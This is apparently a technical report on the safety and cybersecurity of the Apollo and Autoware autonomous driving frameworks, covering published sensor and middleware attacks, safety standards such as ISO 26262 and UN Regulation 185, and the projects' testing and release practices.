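Another weakness is that the protections depend on the security of the computer they run on. In *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019) bypassed them by spying on the encryption software and by altering a file that records where the sensitive data is. This attack requires a foothold on the vehicle's computer, which makes it much harder than joining an open network. The obvious defence is to keep checking that the software and files are unchanged, which ROS 2's security did not do.

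Ordinary mistakes may be a bigger problem for a small operator. *SROS2* (2022), which presents the tools for managing these protections, acknowledges that distributing the access-control files is still prone to human error. If the planner's file omits one topic, the planner may stop receiving data it needs, and an engineer in a hurry may then turn off the protections.

Security protections also add delay. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) already described a trade-off between security and performance. According to the robot survey, the overhead per message rises when ROS 2 also has to guarantee delivery, which matters most for commands that a robot sends 100 to 1,000 times a second. In Autoware, the large sensor messages are probably the greater concern, because encryption has to process every byte and these messages are already slow to send. The integrator should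 turn the protections on before measuring delays at the busiest stop, because results without them may be too optimistic.

The evidence on these weaknesses concerns ROS 2 and its security tools, not Autoware vehicles. An integrator would have to check which weaknesses remain in the installed release.

Much less evidence has been published on Apollo. *Technical Report* (2022), a threat analysis that uses a model of Apollo 7.0, notes that Cyber RT lets more than one component publish on the same topic. The planner reads the vehicle's position from such a topic, so its safety depends partly on a safeguard elsewhere that stops unauthorised programs from publishing there. When messages pass through shared memory on one computer, as Jung and colleagues describe, network encryption would add little protection. Operating system controls on which programs can read and change that memory matter more.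 Published attacks on Cyber RT itself are hard to find, but this may only mean that few researchers have looked.

Researchers have also done little work on vehicles' connections to the outside world. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in automated vehicles. None studied the channel that delivers map updates or the one that lets a remote operator take control, though a shuttle without a safety driver may well need both.

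### Fooling a detector without fooling the vehicle

Most of the 53 papers are about perception, where findings shifted quickly. A 2017 paper argued that altered images were not a worry for object detectors in automated vehicles, but in 2018 two teams fooled such detectors with physical objects. LiDAR research shifted similarly. In the first experiments of *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying false laser signals from earlier work produced no obstacles in Apollo's perception. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported that a false car just ahead made a vehicle brake hard in Apollo's simulator.

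Shen and colleagues, some of whom worked for Baidu's security team, were more concerned about how researchers tested their attacks. Only 25.4% of the work they reviewed measured the effect on a complete vehicle, real or simulated. The rest tested a single component, usually a detector. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the share was 7.4%, while comparable reviews found 100% for attacks on drones and 94% for attacks on speech recognition. Part of the reason is that a suitable test vehicle can cost about $250,000. There were also about six attacks for every effective defence.

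The team built PASS to make complete tests easier. The platform connects driving software to a simulator and runs different attacks in the same scenarios. PASS can run Apollo and Autoware, but the published example used a simpler system the team had assembled from separate parts. The team reproduced three known attacks that alter the appearance of a stop sign so that a camera misses it, and tested them at five speeds, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light.

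The three attacks worked very well on the detector, and one kept it from detecting the stop sign in more than 90% of the images taken within ten metres. However, two of the attacks never made the vehicle run the sign, and the other did so only at 10 mph (16 km/h), the lowest speed tested.

The vehicle usually stopped because its tracking module keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. The detector had recognised the sign from farther away, and at normal speeds the vehicle reached the sign before the tracker deleted it. At 10 mph the approach took longer, and the tracker deleted the sign before the vehicle arrived.

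This is only partly reassuring for a campus shuttle, whose top speed is close to the speed at which the attack worked. But Autoware takes stop lines from its map, so hiding a sign from the camera would probably affect it less.

A later review with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), traces the steps between a sensor attack and its consequences. An attack that hides an obstacle causes a collision only if it continues without much interruption until the vehicle is close and the framework prioritizes LiDAR over its other sensors. A detection failure in a single frame meets neither condition.

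Newer studies test complete driving systems more often. *AD$^2$* (2026) measures traffic violations and route completion for camera-based end-to-end models in the CARLA simulator, with and without an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) evaluates attacks on driving programs from a public CARLA leaderboard. Neither tests Apollo or Autoware, but such research will become more relevant to Autoware users who switch to learned planners.

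### LiDAR attacks on real vehicles

Two teams have attacked the LiDAR of a real vehicle while Autoware was driving it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used a roadside device that tracks an approaching vehicle and shines laser light at its LiDAR (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). Yahia, Alla and colleagues used only mirrors, which redirect the LiDAR's own light (*Seeing is Deceiving*, 2025). Neither attack requires access to the vehicle's software. Both teams ran their tests on closed sites.

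| Attack | Framework | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser creates a false obstacle | Autoware.AI 1.14.1 | 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped and stayed there during the attack |
| Laser hides a real obstacle | Autoware.AI 1.14.1 | 5 km/h | The vehicle hit an inflatable car, though it normally stopped seven metres short |
| Mirrors create a false obstacle | Autoware.AI | 8 km/h | The car stopped, sometimes very abruptly |
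| Mirrors hide a real obstacle | Autoware.AI | Perception test only | A traffic cone disappeared from Autoware's map of occupied space |

In these tests, the false data passed through the whole framework and changed what a real vehicle did. Yahia and colleagues point out that the planner worked correctly, because it should stop for an obstacle in the perception output.

The results apply less directly to a current release because Autoware.AI is an old generation of the framework, built on the first version of ROS. In the laser tests, it detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The mirror study also names Autoware.AI, but the team recorded its data with ROS 2, so it is not quite clear which version drove the car.

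In other tests, with a car moving at up to 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues checked only whether a detector would find a pedestrian standing beside the lane. With one recent LiDAR, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The team gives 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detected the pedestrian there would stop too late.

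Another LiDAR had pulse fingerprinting, which helps a sensor recognise its own laser pulses. A modified attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure means very little because, even without an attack, the Apollo 6.0 detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance.

*You Can't See Me* (2023) tested a similar hiding attack on the detectors from Apollo and Autoware, and used simulation to study the effect on driving. With a moving vehicle, the attack had a 92.7% success rate at removing 90% of an obstacle's laser points. But in the 60 km/h tests, about 95% of the points apparently had to disappear before the detector was completely fooled.

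Newer LiDARs are harder to attack because they vary the timing of their pulses or use fingerprinting, although manufacturers added these features to prevent interference between sensors. Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles also detect the unusual scattered points that the hiding attacks produce, and slow down when they appear. Before publishing, the team warned several companies that use LiDAR in automated vehicles.

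Yahia and colleagues tested a thermal camera as a way to detect the mirror attack. Its images showed nothing where the false obstacle was supposed to be, and showed the mirror as a cool patch on the road. The camera would work less well in hot weather, when objects and road are at similar temperatures. The researchers also suggest comparing LiDAR readings with those from ordinary cameras and radar, and treating a disagreement as a warning.

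LiDAR's vulnerability to false obstacles comes from how the sensor works, but Autoware's LiDAR-only default makes it harder to defend against because there is no second sensor to check the LiDAR data. Adding cameras won't necessarily solve the problem, because a framework that still gives LiDAR data more weight, as Apollo appears to when it locates objects, may accept the false obstacle anyway.

### Ordinary objects that stop the planner

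An attacker may be able to disrupt driving without deceiving the sensors. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that keep a planner from continuing when it should. Their tool, PlanFuzz, starts from rules about normal driving. For example, a box completely off the road shouldn't stop a vehicle in its lane. The tool then varies the objects within those rules and uses feedback from the planner's code to get closer to a wrong decision.

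PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In simulations and with sensor data from real vehicles, boxes or parked bicycles beside an empty road were enough to stop a vehicle permanently. In another case, a vehicle abandoned a necessary lane change because of a car behind it whose driver had no intention of changing lanes.

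One flaw, found in Apollo 5.0 and confirmed in 6.0, involves the default setting of `obstacle_lat_buffer`, a fixed safety margin that Apollo adds to each stationary object near the lane. If the remaining space is narrower than the vehicle, the planner treats the lane as blocked. ROCAS reduced the same setting to get Apollo past two stationary vehicles.

An integrator can reduce it too, but this leaves less clearance. The design is also part of the problem, because this check has only two outcomes, enough room or a blocked lane. A planner that could slow down and accept a smaller gap would be harder to stop and might not need a smaller margin at normal speed.

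### Do simulated attacks exaggerate the danger?

Shen and colleagues tested one of their stop-sign attacks in a simulator and compared the detector's results with those from 20 real drives. The comparison addresses a common objection that simulated attacks look more dangerous than they are, because the attacker doesn't have to deal with vibration, bad light or poor aim. The average correlation was 0.75, so the simulation accounts for a little over half of the variation in the real results. This is good enough to study general patterns, but the comparison covers only one attack, and only whether the detector saw the sign.

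The same team's other results suggest that testing detectors alone was the larger source of exaggeration about the attacks' danger. The simulated vehicle stopped at most of the signs its detector had missed, so in this case simulating the complete drive made the attacks look less dangerous.

The physical tests confirm that false LiDAR data can stop a real vehicle and, at walking pace, make it hit something, but they don't confirm the worst predictions. The rear-end collisions in the mirror study happened in the CARLA simulator, whose own program drove the front car, while the car behind used a simple rule and braked too late. Sato and colleagues expect hard crashes at higher speeds, but their testing site was too small for Autoware to drive that fast. The AVGuardian collisions have occurred only in simulation, and they depend on an attacker who is already inside the vehicle.

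Over-cautious planning is a problem on public roads as well as in simulators. Wan and colleagues cite a Waymo robotaxi that was held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. A remote operator tried to help and made things worse. Nobody had attacked the vehicle, and the researchers could only suspect a planning fault.

The objection is weakest for slow vehicles, because the physical tests took place at a campus shuttle's normal speeds. A safety driver might have prevented the collision with the inflatable car, but couldn't do much about a sudden false stop. In the mirror tests, the obstacle sometimes appeared only a few metres ahead, and the car braked with a severe jolt at 8 km/h. On a shuttle, that could knock over a standing passenger.

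## How the frameworks measure up to safety and cybersecurity standards

The shuttle could hit a pedestrian because its LiDAR driver software crashed, because its detector missed someone carrying an umbrella, or because an intruder sent it a false message, and a different standard covers each cause. The standards bodies first covered faults and later added documents on inadequate performance, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence. They wrote mainly for carmakers, which can demand paperwork from suppliers they have contracts with, whereas someone who downloads Apollo or Autoware has no such contract.

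### What each standard requires

| Document | Concern | What an organisation has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Hazard analysis, safety goals, requirements and matching test results |
| ISO 21448 | A working system that isn't good enough | Analysis of the conditions that cause poor performance, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | A safety argument for the AI, which extends the work under the two standards above |
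| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | A safety case: claims, arguments and evidence that the product is safe for a stated use |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyberattacks | Threat analysis, security requirements, and a process for handling vulnerabilities after release |
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity | A management system for security risks throughout the vehicle's life |
| UN Regulation 156 | Approval of software updates | A management system for updates, with records of the software in each vehicle |

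The two UN regulations are binding in countries that apply them. The other documents are voluntary, although a regulator or customer can require them.

Under ISO 26262, the development team first lists the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause. It rates each event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation) and controllability (how easily someone could still prevent the harm). Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The team then sets safety goals and breaks them down into requirements for the system, the software and individual units of code. Each level of requirements has its own tests, an arrangement that *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) calls the V-model. The standard also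 requires evidence about individual software components, including those that existed before the project, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this method implicitly treats a system as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. The method also doesn't explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from separate hazards, so a shuttle could have 50 hazards that are each acceptable but together pose an unacceptable risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that AI components rated as needing only ordinary quality management can still cause dangerous behaviour.

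ISO 21448 fills part of the gap by extending the idea of unreasonable risk to hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance (ISO, 2022). According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), UL 4600 is broader still and covers risk assessment explicitly, whereas in ISO 26262 it is implicit in the choice of an ASIL.

For security, ISO/SAE 21434 defines a process and minimum criteria for every phase of a product's life. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports criticism that the standard is too abstract. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (2020) found that the draft standard already mentioned a security counterpart to the safety case, so an integrator will need to argue that the system is secure as well as list its defences.

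### The new rules for driverless vehicles

None of these documents is a complete set of rules for approving driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two texts meant to provide one. A Global Technical Regulation gives countries such as China and the United States a basis for their national rules. Under draft Regulation 185, an authority in one participating country can approve a vehicle type, and the other participating countries recognise the approval.

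Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and credible tests, and will have to record driving data and monitor their vehicles in service. They must also show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describe an approach that relies more on the management system,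 the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This suits a technology that changes quickly but is difficult for a small integrator. A fixed braking test would have given the shuttle's team a clear target, but for a safety case the team has to construct its own argument.

The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles, including buses, and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It would probably cover a shuttle on public roads. Some details are still open. In May 2026, experts discussed whether the definition of "other road user" should include animals, and some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question. Official guidance on interpreting the rules was also still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

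China is preparing a mandatory national standard on the same basis. It will have more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and stronger rules on user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). In June, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that the drafting was finished and the approval process had begun. An integrator using Apollo in China should plan around this standard, since the global text doesn't bind a manufacturer until a country adopts it.

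Japan, where Autoware began, has allowed Level 4 services under a national permit system since April 2023. It also applies UN vehicle regulations and co-chaired the UN group that drafted the new rules, so Regulation 185 is likely to matter to shuttle operators there. The European Union already has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March 2026. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) cites a UN notice from this year that proposes amendments to the older UN rules, apparently to Regulation 156.

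### Apollo's code and the ISO 26262 guidelines

ISO 26262 includes recommendations on how to write and test software, and these become stricter as the ASIL rises. For example, functions should be small and simple, programmers should limit their use of global variables (values that any part of a program can change), and tests should exercise the different branches of the code. Software tools can measure much of this automatically.

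Tabani and colleagues (2019) applied these guidelines to Apollo in *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262*. They used counts and qualitative judgements to assess its compliance with many of the recommendations on design, implementation and testing. They started from the premise that driving software is larger and more complex than other software in a car, and that much of it comes from the mainstream market and was written without safety standards in mind. The weaknesses that CodeQL later flagged in Apollo's satellite-positioning library fit this concern.

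Compliance with coding guidelines is useful but indirect evidence of safety. A complicated function is harder to test and easier to break, but it may still work, and a planner with simple code can still stop the car too late. The guidelines also cover only part of the standard. Code can follow them even if nobody has specified what the planner must do to keep a pedestrian safe, in which case it has no safety requirement to meet.

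The measurements are also out of date. Apollo has reached version 11.0, with new detection models and built-in responses to faults that it didn't have in 2019. These changes may have fixed some of the old problems and introduced others. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) cites the work of Tabani and colleagues but examines research code for perception instead of measuring Apollo again. An integrator could repeat the automatic counts on the installed release with fairly little effort, starting with the modules the shuttle uses. The results would help the integrator decide where to focus code review, but not whether the shuttle should carry passengers.

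### A hazard analysis of Apollo's perception

*Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving* (Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) assesses the perception system of Apollo 7.0 for one use, driving on a 3.4-kilometre section of the A270, a Dutch highway. The assessment starts from the hazards instead of the code.

Their data package, *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022), contains the intermediate steps. The team described the road and its conditions, listed the hazards, rated the risks and set safety goals for the whole system. It then derived goals for individual components using fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. From these component goals it wrote separate requirements for traditional software and for machine learning. It then looked for design decisions in Apollo that met each requirement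 and recorded a verdict with the reason.

Apollo's design met 38 of the 58 requirements, including every requirement for traditional software. All 20 failures concerned machine learning. Bug counts and coding guidelines are poor at revealing these weaknesses, so the study is a valuable addition to them. It also suggests that integrators should worry more about the trained detectors than about the ordinary code around them.

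However, a requirement met in the design may still fail on the road. For instance, a check for missing sensor data may be too slow. The study also covers only perception. Because the hazards of a highway differ from those of a campus, a shuttle operator could reuse the method and some of the requirements but would have to repeat the ratings. Published analyses of this kind for Autoware are hard to find.

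### From one hazard to the evidence

The campus shuttle illustrates such an analysis. Suppose the LiDAR driver stalls just before a pedestrian walks out from behind a hedge. A later module keeps publishing the last list of objects, so the planner receives regular messages and continues at 15 km/h. The hazardous event is that the shuttle drives towards a pedestrian without braking.

ISO 26262 has numbered classes for each rating. A collision at this speed could cause severe injuries that the person would probably survive, which is S2. The shuttle meets pedestrians all day, so exposure is E4, the highest class. If nobody on board can brake, controllability is C3, the worst class, and the combination gives ASIL C. With an attentive safety driver, the team might justify C2, which would lower the result to ASIL B. The required level therefore depends on how the operator uses the shuttle, even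 though the code is the same in both cases.

The safety goal is that the shuttle must not hit a pedestrian in its path. To turn this into a software requirement, the team needs to know how old the object data can be. Suppose the hedge hides people until the shuttle is seven metres away, the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² to protect standing passengers, and the team wants it to stop one metre short of anyone in its path. Planning, control and brake delay take another 0.2 seconds.

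| | At 15 km/h | At 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed for braking | 4.3 m | 1.9 m |
| Distance left for reacting | 1.7 m | 4.1 m |
| Time left for reacting | 0.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Greatest permissible age of the object data | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |

At 15 km/h, the requirement could be that the shuttle must start to brake if the scan behind the object list is more than 0.2 seconds old. The age has to be measured from the time of the scan, because the time of the message would look normal even if the sensor driver had stalled.

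This requirement also applies to a detector that is working but slow. On the computer in the ADPerf tests, Apollo's object data could be up to about a third of a second old, so a shuttle with that computer would keep braking for no visible reason. The integrator could buy a faster computer, but driving past the hedge at 10 km/h would be cheaper and leave a much larger margin.

To gather evidence, the team would review the code that reads the scan time, stop the LiDAR data during simulated and closed-site drives, and record how long the shuttle takes to start braking. It would also measure the age of the data at the busiest stop and the braking distance with a full load. If the shuttle brakes less strongly when full, the figures in the table are wrong and the requirement has to change.

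### Why nobody can simply certify the repository

A certificate for Apollo or Autoware as a whole would save every integrator a great deal of work, but an assessor would have trouble deciding what to certify. The ASIL in the example depended on the shuttle's speed, surroundings and safety driver, none of which are in the repository.

The code may also change during integration. *Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware* (2019) describes how a team fitted Apollo to a research car called fortuna. The team added its own adapters for localization and vehicle control, and modified the framework because the car spread its computing over several machines. An assessment of the original code would not have covered the software that drove fortuna.

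The development process is another difficulty. Under ISO 26262, an assessor expects to trace each piece of safety-related software back to a requirement and forward to a test, but the volunteers and outside companies who contribute to Autoware do not necessarily work this way. The public development history gives an assessor more to examine than many commercial suppliers would, including who proposed a change and what reviewers objected to. But a reviewer's approval on GitHub shows only that somebody accepted the change, which may not correspond to any safety requirement.

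One edit to a settings file can invalidate even a careful assessment. For example, switching to the Diffusion Planner changes more than the planner. A certificate that didn't specify such settings would provide little assurance about the vehicle on the road.

### How an integrator might use an uncertified framework

Chipmakers face a similar problem, since they don't know which car will contain their product. ISO 26262 lets them develop a "safety element out of context", a component with written assumptions about its use, which the buyer has to check. Autoware's localization module could come with such assumptions, for example a maximum speed and a maximum error in the LiDAR's alignment.

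This fits an open framework well in principle, and it would divide responsibility more clearly than the current disclaimers do. But many of the numbers, including the maximum alignment error, don't exist yet. Someone would also have to take responsibility for the assumptions, and Baidu's disclaimer makes that unlikely for Apollo.

The integrator can also rely less on the framework by adding a much simpler safety monitor that can brake the shuttle and developing that monitor to the strict standard. ISO 26262 allows two elements to share a safety requirement in this way if they are sufficiently independent. A separate sensor and a small program that stops the shuttle when something is too close would be far easier to analyse than the whole of Apollo.

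However, like the safety gate in Autoware 2.0, the monitor needs its own source of perception data. It also has to check the vehicle's actual motion, because a monitor that checked only the planned path could miss the vehicle departing from it. Jing (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*, tested in simulation how well Apollo 8.0's controller follows the planned path and found 14 new bugs, which the developers acknowledged and addressed.

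Braking can itself be dangerous, as the jolts in the mirror attacks showed. But stopping is usually the safest response for a slow shuttle on a private campus, so this approach is probably the most practical one available. A monitor that can only stop the vehicle would be much harder to justify on a motorway.

An integrator can also freeze one version and qualify it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* mentions that ISO 26262 has provisions for pre-existing software, including arguments based on a record of successful use. The team would choose a release, remove the modules it doesn't need, fix the settings and test exactly that combination. The stable Autoware Core would be easier to start with than all of Universe, but the shuttle would probably still need some Universe packages.

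Experience with Linux suggests that safety certification takes persistence. The automotive software company ETAS (2026) notes several attempts to take Linux towards certification, including the projects SIL2LinuxMP and ELISA, and sees renewed momentum. Linux at least has an extensive record of use to support a safety argument. Neither the Apollo nor the Autoware project has published the distances driven and failure counts needed for a similar argument.

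The need to fix vulnerabilities makes it harder to freeze the software at an assessed version. An integrator who leaves known vulnerabilities in third-party components to preserve an assessment may break the duty to manage security risks, but after each update, someone has to decide which tests to repeat. Freezing works better if the team keeps the assessed part small and can run most of those tests automatically.

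### What security practitioners think of the rules

Even large carmakers find the security requirements difficult to apply. Jing and colleagues interviewed 15 automotive cybersecurity experts about ISO/SAE 21434, Regulation 155 and related Chinese standards between November 2022 and March 2023. The experts had about six years' experience on average and worked for carmakers, suppliers or companies that were both.

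Eleven of them carried out threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the central method of ISO/SAE 21434. The analyst lists what needs protection, works out how someone could attack it, and rates the likelihood and the harm. All eleven complained that the method lacked objective criteria and still required a lot of manual work. One said that a carmaker and its supplier could analyse the same product and get very different results.

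Regulation 155 includes a list of threats and countermeasures, but 14 of the 15 experts thought the listed threats came largely from other fields and were not the common ones in cars. On a scale of one to five, they gave the regulation's threat descriptions an average of 2.77, while a Chinese standard scored 2.72. Advice on security testing scored especially low.

The carmakers' experts also didn't know how much protection was enough. One asked whether a digital key was acceptable if an attacker could reach its communication channel but couldn't do any damage. Another objected that certification bodies interpret the vague requirements themselves, and "what they say goes". This may help explain why the carmakers' representatives described passing the assessment as their main concern. One said their company had already considered every threat on the list and didn't rely on the regulation for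 security.

Fifteen interviews can't show how common each problem is across the industry. The researchers also developed a tool for automating threat analysis, which gave them some reason to find the existing method inefficient. But the complaints match the earlier criticism that ISO/SAE 21434 is too abstract, and they come from people who have to apply it. Companies have had more than three years of practice since then, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

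The interviews were about cars in general, so their relevance to Apollo and Autoware is inferred. More specific rules would probably help a shuttle operator even more than a carmaker, because the operator is less likely to have a security department that can work out what the rules leave unspecified. Open code should make it easier to identify what needs protection. One expert said this task often took over half the time of an analysis, because suppliers left out information and the team had to keep asking for it. The shuttle's integrator can read the source code instead, but if the answer isn't there, no supplier is under contract to provide it.

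## What the projects and integrators check before release

The shuttle's integrator has no supplier under contract, so it depends on what the developers of Autoware and Apollo test before they publish a change. Autoware's developers do much of this testing in public. Most changes to Apollo come from Baidu employees, who probably do much of their testing inside the company, so an outsider can see much more of how an Autoware change was tested than an Apollo one.

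### Review and automated checks

According to the Autoware Foundation's *Pull request guidelines*, a developer who wants to change Autoware first opens an issue and agrees on an approach with the maintainers, then writes and tests the code. For most packages, GitHub automatically assigns reviewers from the list of maintainers. Once they approve the change, anyone with write access can merge it.

Contributors largely decide what to test, and the guidelines only recommend that they summarize the results. The Autoware Foundation's *AI contribution policy* is stricter for contributors who relied heavily on an AI tool. They must name the tool, state what they personally read, and list the tests, simulations or hardware they used. They must also confirm that any AI-written test fails without the change. Asking everyone who changes the planner to confirm this about their tests would be sensible,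 since a human can also write a test that passes whatever the code does.

The Autoware Foundation's *CI checks* describes the automated checks on pull requests. Once someone labels a pull request, a program builds the changed packages and their dependencies, and runs their tests on two versions of ROS 2. In Autoware Universe, it also builds packages in other repositories that depend on the changed ones, and two static analysis tools check the C++ code.

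The list includes a spelling check, which is compulsory in Autoware Universe, so a misspelt word could delay the cyclist fix. It includes no simulated driving, so a planner that still drives too close to the cyclist could pass the checks if it passes its unit tests. Developers may well run simulations anyway, but these checks don't require them.

The Autoware Foundation also advertises "100% code coverage" for Autoware Core. This is the foundation's own claim, and coverage measures only how much of the code the tests run. A test can run every line of a braking function without checking where the vehicle stops. The claim also doesn't extend to Autoware Universe, which the shuttle would normally need.

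Apollo's repository has long included a script that builds the code, checks its style and runs the unit tests. According to its help text, developers should run it before they submit anything.

### Scenario suites in the Autoware Evaluator

Autoware's developers have a platform for simulated driving, the Autoware Evaluator. The Autoware Foundation's *Planning evaluation using scenarios* explains it with an example close to the cyclist fix. A bicycle stands in the car's lane and sets off at 2 metres per second when the car comes within ten metres. The car passes the test if it reaches its goal and fails if it hits the bicycle. A car that brakes violently or comes within ten centimetres of the handlebars can still pass, so the shuttle's team would want to add conditions on braking and distance.

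The Evaluator groups scenarios with the same testing purpose into suites, and suites for the same use, such as a bus on public roads, into catalogs. It can run many scenarios in parallel, compare two versions of the software and replay a failure. In an undated example from the bus catalog, Autoware passed 183 of the 198 scenarios in one suite. One of the failed scenarios ran at four vehicle speeds and failed at three because of a check on whether the vehicle had stopped.

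A 92% pass rate isn't necessarily alarming, since some scenarios may be deliberately hard or out of date. But a shuttle operator would want to know whether the 15 failures involved pedestrians at bus stops or an awkward parking manoeuvre. Outsiders can't easily find out, because access to the Evaluator requires a TIER IV account and an invitation. The foundation intends to open its part of the platform.

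The Scenario Simulator used for the tests is public and runs on an ordinary computer. According to the instructions, an integrator must supply a point cloud map, but the simulation doesn't use it, so these tests don't cover localization against that map. The example command loads the sample vehicle and sample sensors, so an integrator has to replace both to test the shuttle.

Dreamland, Baidu's cloud simulation service for Apollo, is similar. It has offered hand-made scenarios and others derived from recorded drives, and it automatically grades each run on collisions, speeding, running red lights and the like. Here too, a good grade for Baidu's standard vehicle and maps may not hold for the shuttle.

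Chodowiec, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to assume an operational design domain (ODD) when they compared Autoware and Apollo, because they needed one to choose a scenario and set pass and fail criteria. They propose that both projects describe their ODDs in the ISO 34503 format. Without such descriptions, two teams can run the same scenario and disagree about whether the framework was meant to handle it.

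### Replaying recorded drives

Developers can also test new code on data from a real drive. TIER IV's *perception reproducer* checks such a run against pass and fail conditions, using measurements of planning, control and processing time. It then sends a single result to the Evaluator. If the shuttle braked late behind a cyclist, the team could test the corrected planner on a recording of that drive before testing it on the road.

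Replay is limited because the recorded cyclist can't react. If the new planner slows down earlier or moves over, the cyclist still rides exactly as before. The result becomes less informative as the new drive departs further from the recorded one.

Apollo can also record and replay the messages between its modules. Cheng and colleagues, who include Baidu employees, proposed in August 2026 that developers keep the configuration, run record and replay data with each submitted code change. A reviewer of the cyclist fix could then check which settings were active and replay the drive that prompted it, to tell whether the improvement came from the new code or from a different braking table.

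This would address a weakness in both projects, since code changes are public but the vehicle configurations behind them usually aren't. Apollo does not require it of contributors, though, and a public project might struggle to apply it to every change because camera recordings are large and show people's faces.

### How a fix reaches the shuttle

Autoware's maintainers release a new version about once a month. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Versioning and the release process*, they first release the separate repositories and update the list of versions that belong together. They then try the whole system by hand in "various demos", make sure the automated build passes and publish the release. They issue a patch release if there is a critical bug.

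The page doesn't specify which demos the maintainers run or what counts as passing. It also doesn't mention the Evaluator or set a minimum pass rate for its suites. The maintainers may be stricter in practice, but integrators can't cite those checks as evidence unless they are documented.

Frequent releases deliver the cyclist fix quickly, but they also include every other change made that month. The move to version 2.0 was especially disruptive. 日本時事新聞 reported that model files downloaded for version 1.9.0 or earlier don't work with the new launch settings, and that the old installation script is gone. An integrator who wants only one fix can merge it into the frozen copy instead, but the maintainers may never have tested that combination of code.

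Apollo's releases have been much less frequent, judging by those in the CodeQL study. Integrators therefore face fewer disruptive upgrades but wait longer for fixes, unless they take them directly from GitHub.

| Step | Autoware | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Documented, and visible in each pull request | Visible for public pull requests, but mostly of work by Baidu employees |
| Build and unit tests | Documented, with results visible in each pull request | Test script visible in the repository |
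| Test coverage | 100% asserted for Core | No comparable claim considered here |
| Scenario tests | Documented, but Evaluator results require an invitation | Documented for Dreamland |
| Replay | Documented | Documented, and proposed as a record for each change |
| Release | About monthly, after manual demos | Longer intervals, with release notes |

### Reporting a vulnerability

Someone who discovers that a false message can stop the shuttle from braking needs a way to tell the developers privately, so they can fix the problem before attackers learn of it. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides a way to do this for the common packages of ROS 2. The policy covers part of the middleware but not Autoware's own planner or detectors.

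In August 2026, the contents list of the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Documentation* included no page on reporting vulnerabilities. Many projects keep their reporting policy on GitHub instead, so Autoware may still have one. The integrator should find the right contact for each framework before the shuttle goes into service.

In a forum discussion, *Secure development lifecycle process on Autoware*, a contributor from the software company Apex.AI described a threat analysis from August 2019. The security firm Alias Robotics had examined Apex.AI's code and parts of Autoware.Auto, and found a few ways to attack the Autoware code. Apex.AI meant to publish the full report but held it back because some repairs were unfinished, and it was giving priority to its own product. Withholding details of an unfixed flaw is reasonable, but doing so left other users unable to check whether they were affected.

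When the automotive security company AutoCrypt joined the project, the Autoware Foundation promised a more proactive approach and said that its members and users already had the necessary safeguards. The foundation probably could not know this about every user, especially since ROS 2's network protections are off by default.

### Checks that run while the vehicle drives

Some faults will get through the checks before release, so Autoware's planning validator also checks trajectories while the vehicle is driving. The project describes four groups of these checks, covering the trajectory's age, its shape, and possible collisions at intersections and with vehicles behind.

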